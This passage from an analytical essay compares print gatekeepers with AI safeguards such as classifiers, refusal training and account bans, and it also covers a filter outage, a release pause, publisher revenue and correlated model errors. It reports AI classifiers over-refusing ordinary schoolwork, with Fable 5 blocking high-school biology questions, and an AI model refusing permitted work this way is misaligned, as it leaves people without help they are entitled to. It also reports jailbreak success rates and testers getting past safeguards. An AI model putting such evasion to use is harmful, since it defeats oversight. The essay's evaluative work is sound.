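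The research behind Anthropic's system produced some of the clearest figures on any of these barriers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 10,000 prompts designed to extract forbidden answers. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but the system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 wrongly refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Even at that rate, a popular service would interrupt 50,000 of every 100 million harmless exchanges.

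OpenAI reported that a similar monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models would have blocked all but four of 309 dangerous conversations (98.7%). The test did not account for people who try again after being blocked, as a determined person would. Professional testers have got past every kind of safeguard described here, and companies pay them to report how they did it so that the gaps can be closed.

Anthropic accepted many more wrong refusals with its more powerful models of 2026. It admitted at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes stop harmless requests. An outside tester gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, and the classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

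That test was informal, with few questions in each subject, and it doesn't show how often ordinary users are blocked. But a filter that stops schoolwork more often than virology is reacting to the subject as a whole, which is easier to recognise than the danger. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the new model's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Claude Opus 5's, though the passage is mainly about computer security.

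A company can switch off a classifier for one customer, which it can't do with filtered training data. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic lets some approved users work without the biology filters. That flexibility also makes a classifier easy to switch off by accident.

### Reviewing accounts and banning users

The last safeguard is a review of what a person has done over time. Anthropic runs slower and more accurate classifiers on stored conversations. They can't stop an answer that someone has already read, but they can find a pattern that no single question would reveal. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators then examine what the person was doing, try to identify them, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the other safeguards.

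In September 2026 Anthropic published five biology cases from this work. In one, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful. Staff kept investigating because the research was to take place at a military institute. They found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

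In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. The classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, but the weaker ones still helped with study design and analysis.

Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm. Their research resembled the H5N1 bird flu studies and could have helped with vaccines. Banning the users was easier because they had also broken the rules on where Claude is available. If they had been in a permitted country, the company would have had to decide alone whether legitimate science was too dangerous to assist, without the 23 advisers who argued over the bird flu papers.

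Anthropic observes that people who state a harmful purpose are usually the less sophisticated ones, so few of the worrying users would meet Bunge's test for refusing a library reader. Anthropic acts on suspicion, and it has much more information than a librarian did. It also reads conversations that a library would have kept confidential.

Honest users are sometimes banned too. From July to December 2025, people filed 52,000 appeals against bans of every kind, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 of the bans, or about 3%. The low rate may mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that Anthropic, which decides the appeals itself, seldom reverses its own decisions.

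### Are these independent layers?

The four barriers fail in different ways. A cleverly worded question might get past the model's refusal training but still produce an answer that a classifier recognises. If both miss it, an investigator may notice the tenth such question from the same account. These safeguards are better than those behind Putnam's mushroom encyclopedia or the newspapers that printed an unread reading list.

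But every safeguard depends on the same idea of what is dangerous. If Anthropic's specialists overlook a kind of threat, the training filter will leave documents about it in the data, the refusal examples won't mention it, the classifiers will let questions about it through and the investigators won't look for it. Imperiale and Casadevall had the same worry about reviewers who all work from one list of germs.

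The barriers also share equipment and managers, and in 2026 Anthropic discovered a failure that such sharing can cause. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure in its August risk report. Anthropic pays outside workers to chat with its models and rate the replies. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any of these chats. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

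The cause was a single setting, meant for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping. These safeguards seemed separate on paper, but both depended on that setting, and once it was used there were no records to review later. A third check, the screening of workers, was also weak. Outside firms recruited the workers, and Anthropic found that many of these firms could not have screened out even someone trying to make an already known weapon. The model's training to refuse presumably still worked, since the setting didn't alter the model.

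This was a common-cause failure, and some invented figures illustrate how much damage one can do. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of dangerous requests and later review misses half of those, so 1% get through. If one faulty setting then disables both checks on 1% of the traffic, the share getting through roughly doubles, to 1.99%. Cutting the classifier's miss rate to 0.2% would only lower that share to 1.1%, because almost all the requests still getting through would come from the unchecked traffic.

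Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the workers had sent and marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no help an attacker could have used. This is fairly reassuring, although the review relied on one Claude model to judge conversations with others, and it may miss the same problems they do.

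### The case for one company, and the case against

A single company can repair its safeguards quickly. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new weakness, and the repair protects every user of that model. The Lancet, by contrast, took almost twelve years to retract the MMR paper. Separate organisations would also have to tell one another about each weakness, which could slow the repair and would mean more people who might leak it.

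The company can also see a user's requests together. Each of Hauptman's 13 libraries received only one of his requests, but someone who asks Claude 13 related questions may leave a single record that an investigator can read as a whole. Such a record helps most with the long, many-step projects that worried Anthropic's experts.

The third advantage is consistent rules, since a person who is refused can't simply try the next outlet. Anthropic's rule covers only Anthropic, though, which weakens this argument. The service it banned in May 2026 sent another company's model the requests that Claude refused. Rivals with different rules give refused users somewhere else to ask, which also helps the biology student whose homework Fable 5 won't discuss.

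However, the two kinds of mistake a safeguard can make don't affect the company that runs it equally. A wrong refusal annoys a customer immediately, while a missed danger will almost certainly lead to nothing, and if it does lead to disaster, most of the harm will fall on other people. Over time this should push a company towards looser filters. So far Anthropic has moved towards stricter filters for its strongest models, perhaps because a scandal would be expensive or because its staff care about the risk, but a future chief executive need not act on either reason.

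Anthropic also decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, and in its 2025 document it reserves the right to turn them off if it finds that the model is not. That is reasonable if the model proves weak, but the same company designs the test, interprets the result and sells the product. A publisher also judged and sold its own books, though readers could at least hope that a reviewer, bookseller or librarian would look at them afterwards.

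Outsiders have seen little of this process. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern itself, can order an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not done so and thinks it should next time. The public learned about the 11 months without filters because Anthropic chose to disclose the gap, which is to its credit, but a company that stayed silent about a similar gap would look safer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that experts want governments to regulate powerful models instead of relying on the industry to police itself.

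The four barriers have real advantages, mostly in how well they work in ordinary use. The objections mostly concern what happens when Anthropic itself makes a mistake or changes its mind. The barriers provide several layers of protection against a clever user, but something closer to one layer against a bad decision by the company.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse had improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was to ensure safety and security keep up with the pace of development. A separate decision delayed the training of the next model.

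In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of a model being misused "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". The pause follows from that view. If the filters aren't ready, a developer can hold back the model, as a publisher can hold back a doubtful book. Holding back the model is the most reliable barrier against outside users because they can't reach it at all, but it also blocks every honest request.

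The decision is also fairly strong evidence that the existing safeguards are not good enough. A company with a commercial interest in releasing its next model would be unlikely to announce that its filters need work if it thought they were adequate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the pause hurt it less with investors than one might expect. The pause came while people who work on AI safety, once among the company's closest allies, were increasingly critical of it.

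Amodei needed no regulator's permission to start the pause, and Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough to end it. The pause doesn't bind OpenAI, Google or the developers of open-weight models, and it doesn't withdraw the models Anthropic has already released. It also wouldn't have closed the gap the company found in April, because those 50,000 contractors weren't using the public product.

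## Which functions were lost, which were kept and which moved

The move from print to AI has strengthened some protections and weakened others. Anthropic's filters stop requests that a reference librarian would have answered, but nobody reads a Google Overview before it appears. The table lists eight functions that editors, booksellers and librarians used to perform. The print column describes how well each one worked in the cases, and the other columns show how it compares with print.

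| Function | Print | Library | AI search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Patchy (Rodale's raw morels) | Kept for books, nearly absent at the desk (Hauptman's explosives) | Weakened (the invented hot dog champion) | Strengthened against hazardous requests (Anthropic's classifiers) |
| Verification | Uneven (the BMJ's planted errors) | Weakened: librarians check for a source, not its truth (the 55 percent rule) | Weakened (the Munich publishers) | Weakened (the poisoned family in Wuhan) |
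| Delay | Months or years, often unused (the summer reading list) | Weakened (five minutes per question) | Lost (Overviews written during the search) | Lost for answers, kept for new models (the November pause) |
| Effort required of the reader | High (Morland's six months of research) | Weakened: the librarian finds the book, the reader studies it (Hauptman) | Mostly lost (sources opened on 1% of visits) | Mostly lost (the Opus 4 planning trial) |
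| Referral to a better source | Occasional (mycologists recommending known authors) | Strengthened (health librarians) | Weakened: links that few people open (the Pew study) | Weakened: requests for more evidence, made too often (Quesma's photographs) |
| A named responsible party | Named but seldom liable (the mushroom encyclopedia) | Kept at the desk, weakened by telephone (the Valentine's Day calls) | Strengthened in Germany, unsettled in the US (the Munich publishers) | Kept: one company to complain to (Doubao's mushroom advice) |
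| Public correction | Slow but visible (the Lancet's retraction) | Weakened: no record of who had read the page (the Los Alamos reports) | Weakened: removal without notice (the liver test Overviews) | Weakened: a mistake seen on one phone (the man in Zhuji) |
| A choice of sources | Wide (the readers who exposed the reading list) | Kept, with gaps (Texas school libraries) | Weakened: one answer above the links (the Pew study) | Weakened, but rival companies remain (the service banned in May 2026) |

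Several of these judgments are close. Google is easier to hold responsible than Putnam was, but the only evidence is one preliminary German ruling. A chatbot that asks for another photograph of a mushroom does part of a librarian's job, and a better-tuned one could do it well.

### Refusing more, and helping more

A chatbot with Anthropic's classifiers refuses people far more readily than a librarian does, but it also gives more help to those it doesn't refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a library refuses nobody and that 1% of people with a dangerous plan can make use of the books it provides. A chatbot refuses 95% of such people, but it explains each step and answers follow-up questions, so 20% of the rest can use what they learn. That is 1% of the total (5% × 20%), the same as at the library. A chatbot therefore has to refuse much more often than a librarian to be equally safe,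 and more often still if it attracts more people with such plans.

Classifiers built to recognise help with weapons would also let a wrong heating time for green beans straight through.

### Testing the writer instead of the text

A copy editor reads the page that the customer will read. An AI company can't read millions of answers a day this way, so it tests a sample and uses the results to decide whether the model is good enough to release.

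The great advantage of testing the model is that an improvement applies to every later answer. Google's change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 removed about 40% of the wrong answers in Oumi's test. No publisher could make such a correction to all the books it had already sold. But an average score doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so the home canner using a model that is right 91% of the time can't tell from the score whether a particular heating time is correct.

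The loss of delay probably matters less than it seems, because a delay only helps if somebody uses the time, and nobody did with the summer reading list. A company that delays a model's release can use the time to find faults that affect many answers, such as a weak filter, but it will still miss most individual mistakes.

### Why a private mistake is hard to notice

Everyone who checks a printed recipe or table sees the same text, but a chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question.

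Suppose one reader in 1,000 knows enough to recognise a dangerous heating time. If a book contains the error, it will mislead about 1,000 people on average before an expert reads it. If a chatbot gives the dangerous time in 2% of its answers, it will mislead about the same number before an expert sees the error, though about 50,000 people will have asked by then.

An expert who finds an error in a book can post the page number, and anyone who owns a copy can check it. If she finds the error in a chatbot's answer, she has only a screenshot. She will probably get the right answer if she repeats the question, and a journalist who tries to reproduce the mistake will need about 50 attempts. Neither of them can tell whether the error was a one-off or reaches thousands of people a week.

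The company that runs a chatbot can often look for errors in its answers, because it may store the conversations, as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats. Anyone with a copy of a printed work could check it for errors, but the company has by far the best view of what its chatbot tells people, and it decides what to look for and whether to announce what it finds.

### Had the web already removed the layers?

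People could publish a bad canning guide without an editor long before ChatGPT, on a website or through Amazon. Someone who compares AI with a careful publishing house may be comparing it with something most readers had already stopped using. Discussing chatbots that flatter people, Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to measure the harm chatbots do, we have to compare them with whatever they replace, and that we may not yet know what that is.

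For news, the alternative to a chatbot is often a social media feed. John Battelle, a technology writer, cites the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, in which more than half of respondents, for the first time, got their news mainly from platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Trust in the news industry was 37% worldwide, nearly 20 points lower than ten years earlier, and 25% in the United States. A chatbot that searches the web and cites a newspaper may well be better than a feed that an algorithm has arranged to keep people scrolling.

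The objection is largely right about verification and delay. A blogger could publish in a minute, and nobody else had to read the post first.

It is much less convincing for the checks that came after publication, because the web had improved many of them. Amazon reviewers warned about the raw morels, and a blogger exposed the summer reading list. Web pages also usually have an address, and often an author, and everyone who opens one sees roughly the same words. Although the web removed many of the people who stood between an author and publication, it gave readers new ways to catch errors those people would have missed. Private AI answers weaken some of these protections.

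### Do models inherit the editors' work?

AI models learn from edited books and journals, and many search the web while they answer. An AI Overview that correctly summarises a university's canning guide passes on the work of whoever checked the guide. A defender of AI can therefore argue that the layers of publishers, editors, booksellers and librarians still exist and have only moved further from the reader.

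Studies disagree about how credible the sources cited in Overviews are. Xu and colleagues found them more credible on average than the ordinary first-page results, but an earlier study they cite, by Aral and colleagues, found the opposite. Aral and colleagues sorted websites into broad classes, so a rigorous newspaper and a partisan one could count as equals. Xu and colleagues scored each site, which captures such differences, and used more recent searches. Their result is probably the better guide to Google in 2026, although it covers only searches made from one place in the United States.

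Models also repeat the mistakes of people who have no editor. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, The Washington Post reported that an obscure website run by one person had become an important source for chatbots' answers about the vote. Chua (2026) explains in *Where Truth Lies* that the site was not malicious and merely happened to suit the way chatbots collect information. The Post found that chatbots had repeated errors from the site. After the newspaper raised the problem, ChatGPT cited the site much less, while Anthropic's citations of it increased.

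Chua quotes a misinformation researcher as saying that "the attack surface has moved upstream". A propagandist once had to create false material and then find a trusted channel to carry it. Now it may be enough to get an AI system to treat a website as a good source, because the system will then pass the material on to its users.

In this case a newspaper did the checking that the chatbots' makers had not done. So the models benefit from edited publications, but they depend on somebody to keep paying for those publications.

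### What happens to the publishers' income

Many publishers rely on search engines for visitors, who see advertisements or buy subscriptions. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) points out that even a modest fall in these visits can weaken the incentive to produce and maintain content. Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results, and Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but its volunteer editors and donors come from its readers.

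Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in Overviews carried display advertising, which earns publishers money only when people visit the page. Google's own advertisements still appeared on results pages with Overviews, sometimes above them, so Google could earn money from a search that brought the publisher nothing.

The losses publishers report vary widely. In a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, the median publisher's visits from Google fell by 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025, and twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising income. A travel blog, The Planet D, closed after its traffic fell by 90%. The last two are extreme cases, which are more likely to make the news than small losses.

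Other causes also contributed to the fall in visits to news sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separates search visits from direct visits, and both declined after Google introduced Overviews in May 2024. Someone who types in a newspaper's address never sees an Overview, so Overviews can't easily explain the fall in direct visits. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could have affected search visits.

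Google's AI Overviews have almost certainly reduced visits to publishers' sites, because they often give readers the answer. Google News helped publishers by giving readers a headline and a reason to click, and traffic to Spanish publishers fell when it became unavailable in Spain. Nobody has measured how many editors or fact-checkers have lost their jobs because of the drop in visits from Overviews.

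AI companies could replace the lost income by paying for what they use. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that large licensing deals seem to be slowing down, and that one publishing executive said talks had almost stopped. Some companies are trying payment by use instead. In July 2026 the internet company Cloudflare stopped charging AI firms each time they collected a page and began paying publishers when their material contributed to an answer.

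This leaves out much of what an editor does, even though it sounds fair. Pachal cites research suggesting that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers, and he argues that the unused pages still have value. Unused work has value in a newsroom too. An editor who spends a day on a false story and then drops it has protected readers, but has produced nothing that a chatbot can cite or its operator can pay for.

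Publishers also have little bargaining power. A publisher needs the audience that a chatbot can provide more than an AI company needs any single publisher, so a licence can sell for less than the journalism is worth. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calls this imbalance the "real crisis". He wants established outlets and independent creators to form a political coalition, which might support a tax on AI and social media companies.

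For now, AI models can learn from and cite sources that people have checked. If AI answers reduce the income that pays for this checking, future models will have fewer such sources.

### Who the old gates kept out

The older gatekeepers also rejected good work and people they disliked. Mr. Gates admitted that he did little to help a religious minority, and Texas school libraries were less likely to stock books with transgender characters. A teenager whose parents monitor her library account may find it easier to ask a chatbot about the subject of such a book, and a reader who would be embarrassed to ask a librarian about an illness can ask a chatbot instead. An assessment of what is lost should include the people whom the older gatekeepers served badly.

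However, AI companies also restrict access to information. Claude Fable 5's classifiers blocked high-school biology questions that a librarian would probably have helped a pupil answer.

A wrong rejection does less harm when the author can submit the manuscript elsewhere. An author turned down by one publisher can try nine others, but if all ten use the same model to read manuscripts, the author may effectively have only one chance.

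### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as many decision-makers using the same model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it mathematically in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared scoring rule may look like the best choice to each decision-maker, but their shared mistakes can leave society worse off than independent judges who each make more random errors.

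If two publishers replace their manuscript readers with the same program, and it is slightly more accurate than either reader, each publisher has made a sensible choice on its own. But if the program undervalues one kind of good book, both publishers will reject it, whereas the two human readers might have disagreed.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied the people affected. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that if institutions build different systems on the same underlying model, or train them on the same data, the same people will tend to be turned away everywhere. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Peng and Garg later found that monoculture can also help applicants identify a suitable match, though it makes the outcome less certain for those at high risk.

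The hypothesis matters for chatbots because rival companies train their models on much of the same internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The study suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs may all contribute to the correlations.

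*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a way to interpret such numbers. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The study ran groups of ten agents built on the same model, whose errors had a correlation of about 0.68. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4. A market of ten such agents got 67.6% of its forecasts right, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone. Applied roughly to the three rival models, with a correlation of 0.78, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2. A person who asked all three would have gained very little over asking one.

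These figures probably exaggerate how often chatbots share a factual mistake, because even independent forecasters all err in the same direction when something surprising happens. If three careful forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they all miss by 80 points without having copied each other. The answer to a factual question, such as how long to heat a jar of beans, doesn't depend on chance in this way.

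*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more broadly that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we choose. The forecasting tests are good evidence that rival models are far from independent, but we can't infer from them how often three chatbots would give the same wrong heating time.

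### Narayanan's "truth oracle"

In October 2026 Narayanan told a conference on computing and journalism that chatbots could become the default place to settle factual questions (Lichtenberg 2026, *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*). He argued that besides predicting the next word, today's chatbots search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data, and that mistakes common a year earlier, such as an Overview's suggestion to put glue on pizza, have become rare. In his view, people will come to trust chatbots as the remaining errors disappear, much as they came to trust Wikipedia.

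Narayanan thinks people will take "virtually all" straightforward factual questions to chatbots, and estimates that the wider change is about a decade away. Newsrooms would be left with contested questions, storytelling and work that is open about its point of view. He said the change was neither inevitable nor necessarily good, and pointed out that he had never worked in a newsroom.

He is probably right that accuracy will keep improving, and this could outweigh the loss of readers' caution. If 10% of answers are wrong and readers catch half of the errors, 5% of answers mislead someone. If 2% are wrong and readers have stopped checking, 2% mislead someone. The second situation is better for most people, but the remaining errors may last longer because nobody is looking for them.

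The argument is weaker on where facts come from. Narayanan gave who is running for political office as one example of a simple factual question. The website in The Washington Post's story supplied chatbots with this kind of information, and some of it was wrong. A chatbot can find a list of candidates faster than a reader can, but somebody still has to compile the list, check it and correct it when a candidate withdraws.

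Most Americans still don't treat chatbots as an oracle or get news from them. Lichtenberg cites a Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already treated them as an oracle. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did and only 1% preferred them to other sources. Of those who ever got news this way, 57% said they saw inaccurate information at least sometimes, which suggests that many of them don't regard chatbots as an oracle. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that just 8% of adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections.

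AI has spread faster through search engines. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. If AI becomes the default source of facts, many people will come to rely on it through a search box they have used for years, without ever deciding to trust a chatbot.

### How many people rely on one model?

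One AI model can replace publishers, editors, booksellers and librarians only for people who consult nothing else. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, including roughly one in four who use them daily. Many of those who don't use chatbots have probably still seen an AI Overview in search results.

People who use chatbots often use more than one. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The percentages for all seven chatbots on Pew's list add up to 116%, and about half of adults use at least one, so the average user has tried a little over two.

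However, many people who try a second chatbot don't come to rely on it. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. So more than half of users may rely on one company's model for nearly everything they ask an AI. Zou works for a company called Profound and recruited people through an online panel, though she weighted the results to match the wider population of AI users.

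Enthusiasts spread their questions across more assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two in the previous six months. Most of the recruitment was through online technology forums, so the result is weak evidence about the average home canner.

The market doesn't seem to be settling on one company. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied the card payments of 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. They found that each major AI company kept only 20% to 45% of its paying customers for a year, and that switching rose when a company released an important new model. But paying for several services at once had become less common as each became able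 to do more, so people who switch every year may still use only one assistant at a time. Only 2.9% of consumers paid for any of these services, and they may not resemble the people who use the free versions.

Even the 43% in Zou's survey may seldom get a second opinion. Someone who asks Claude about code and ChatGPT about canning beans uses two assistants but gets only one answer to each question. Zou measured which assistant people chose for each kind of task, not how often they asked two assistants the same question.

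For most people, a search engine is still the easiest way to get a second opinion. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) cites an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users also use Google. A canner who doubts ChatGPT's heating time and types "how long to heat green beans" into Google will probably see an AI Overview first. Another company's model wrote it, but that model may have learned from the same web pages as ChatGPT. The links to the canning guides are underneath.

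## Designs that could catch false answers

A home canner who asks ChatGPT for a heating time and then sees Google's answer gets a second opinion by accident. A company could build that comparison into its product. It could also limit answers to trusted sources, pass the question to a person, or publish its mistakes and notify the people who received wrong answers. Parts of all four designs already exist, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

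### Asking a second company's model

A checking system can send the same question to two developers' models and compare the answers. The user sees one answer as usual if they match, and a warning or both answers if they differ. This restores some verification and saves users from comparing the two models themselves.

Suppose each model is wrong on 9% of questions, as Google's Overviews were in Oumi's later test. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.8% of questions (0.09 × 0.09) and exactly one is wrong on 16.4%, which a comparison can flag. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, both models give the same false answer on 2.7% of questions (9% × 0.5 × 0.6), and a comparison can't flag those. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions, assuming in both columns that 60%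 of joint errors match.

| Result | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 828 | 865 |
| Exactly one wrong (flagged) | 164 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different answers (flagged) | 3 | 18 |
| Both wrong, same answer (unnoticed) | 5 | 27 |

When the models share errors, more than five times as many false answers pass unnoticed, but the check still flags 63 of the first model's 90 errors. It also flags 45 questions the first model got right, so a warning is a reason to look further but doesn't prove the first answer is wrong.

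In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

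Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. These tests may exaggerate the problem for everyday questions, because they give both models the same tempting wrong option. Two models that each write down a heating time, without options to choose from, can give many different wrong answers.

The other assumption, that the second model misses half of the first's errors, may be too optimistic for the strongest models. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from company reports by the accounting relationship they described. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 92.8% correct. Each made 35 errors, 27 of them on the same passages. Some passages were ambiguous enough that the human experts disagreed about them, which may explain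 part of the overlap.

### More models, or more different ones

Adding models does not remove the errors they all share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%, because no model had answered those 17 correctly. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%.

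In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors were so similar that the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people gave it, so some of the errors may be matters of interpretation.

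Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each hard science question 50 times. In 77% of cases the model gave the same answer at least 40 times, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but when a user presses "try again" today, the second answer still comes from a model with the same training as the first.

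It seems natural to choose two models that are as different as possible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong on a share of questions equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the illustration, both models are wrong on the same 4.5% of questions, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.45. That ρ is realistic, since Chen measured an average of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of standard tests. A more accurate second model can help as much as a less similar one. Replacing the second model with a less similar one, so that ρ falls to 0.35, would reduce the 4.5% to 3.7%. Replacing it with an equally similar model that is wrong only 6% of the time would reduce it to 3.6%.

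Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using each model's internal activity to read whether it judged a claim true or false. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a different-family pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, barely below the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second method of reading the verdicts, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

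The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The checker asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 20 minutes is long enough for a jar of beans and whether it is too short. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so, they share an error. The method misses errors when a model's two answers are wrong but consistent with each other, and these are more dangerous because the answers sound knowledgeable.

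### Where models already check each other

Cross-checking helps in some tests. *PROVE* (2026), a system for questions about medical images, scores a checker by how often it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. It reports 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, so much of the gain may come from using a better checker rather than from using a different model. The pairing also matters, since in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) one measure of disagreement scored anywhere from 0.59 to 0.88 depending on which small models the researchers combined.

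Microsoft sells a version of this design. In its Researcher tool, a GPT model drafts a report and Claude reviews it for weak sources, gaps and uncited claims. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that the review raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58 points on 100 research tasks, and raised the scores for depth and presentation by more.

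GPT-5.2 did the marking, so it may have overlooked mistakes that it shares with the GPT model that wrote the drafts. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves because the judges mark shared mistakes as correct.

A second Microsoft feature, called Council, shows reports from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model side by side, with a summary of where they disagree. Workplaces need a paid licence to use Claude's review and, according to Microsoft, must also join an early-access programme. A canner with a free chatbot has to compare answers by hand. If one model gives 20 minutes and the other gives 40, the canner still needs a way to choose between them.

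### Answers from an edited collection

The obvious way to decide is to look at a tested canning guide. A company can build this into the system:

1. Editors choose the documents, such as medical guidelines or a university's canning guides.
2. For each question, the system searches only those documents.
3. A model writes an answer from the passages it finds and links each claim to one of them.
4. A separate check compares every claim with its passage and removes any that the passage does not support.
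5. If the collection has nothing relevant, the system tells the user so.

The first two steps restore selection, and the fourth restores part of verification. Comparing an answer with a good source works far better than looking for signs of doubt in the model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested ways to detect a small model's mistakes about scientists. Methods that relied on the model's uncertainty or internal activity scored at most 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while checking against complete profiles of the scientists scored 0.987. The higher score is close to a best case, because the profiles were accurate and contained everything the questions asked about.

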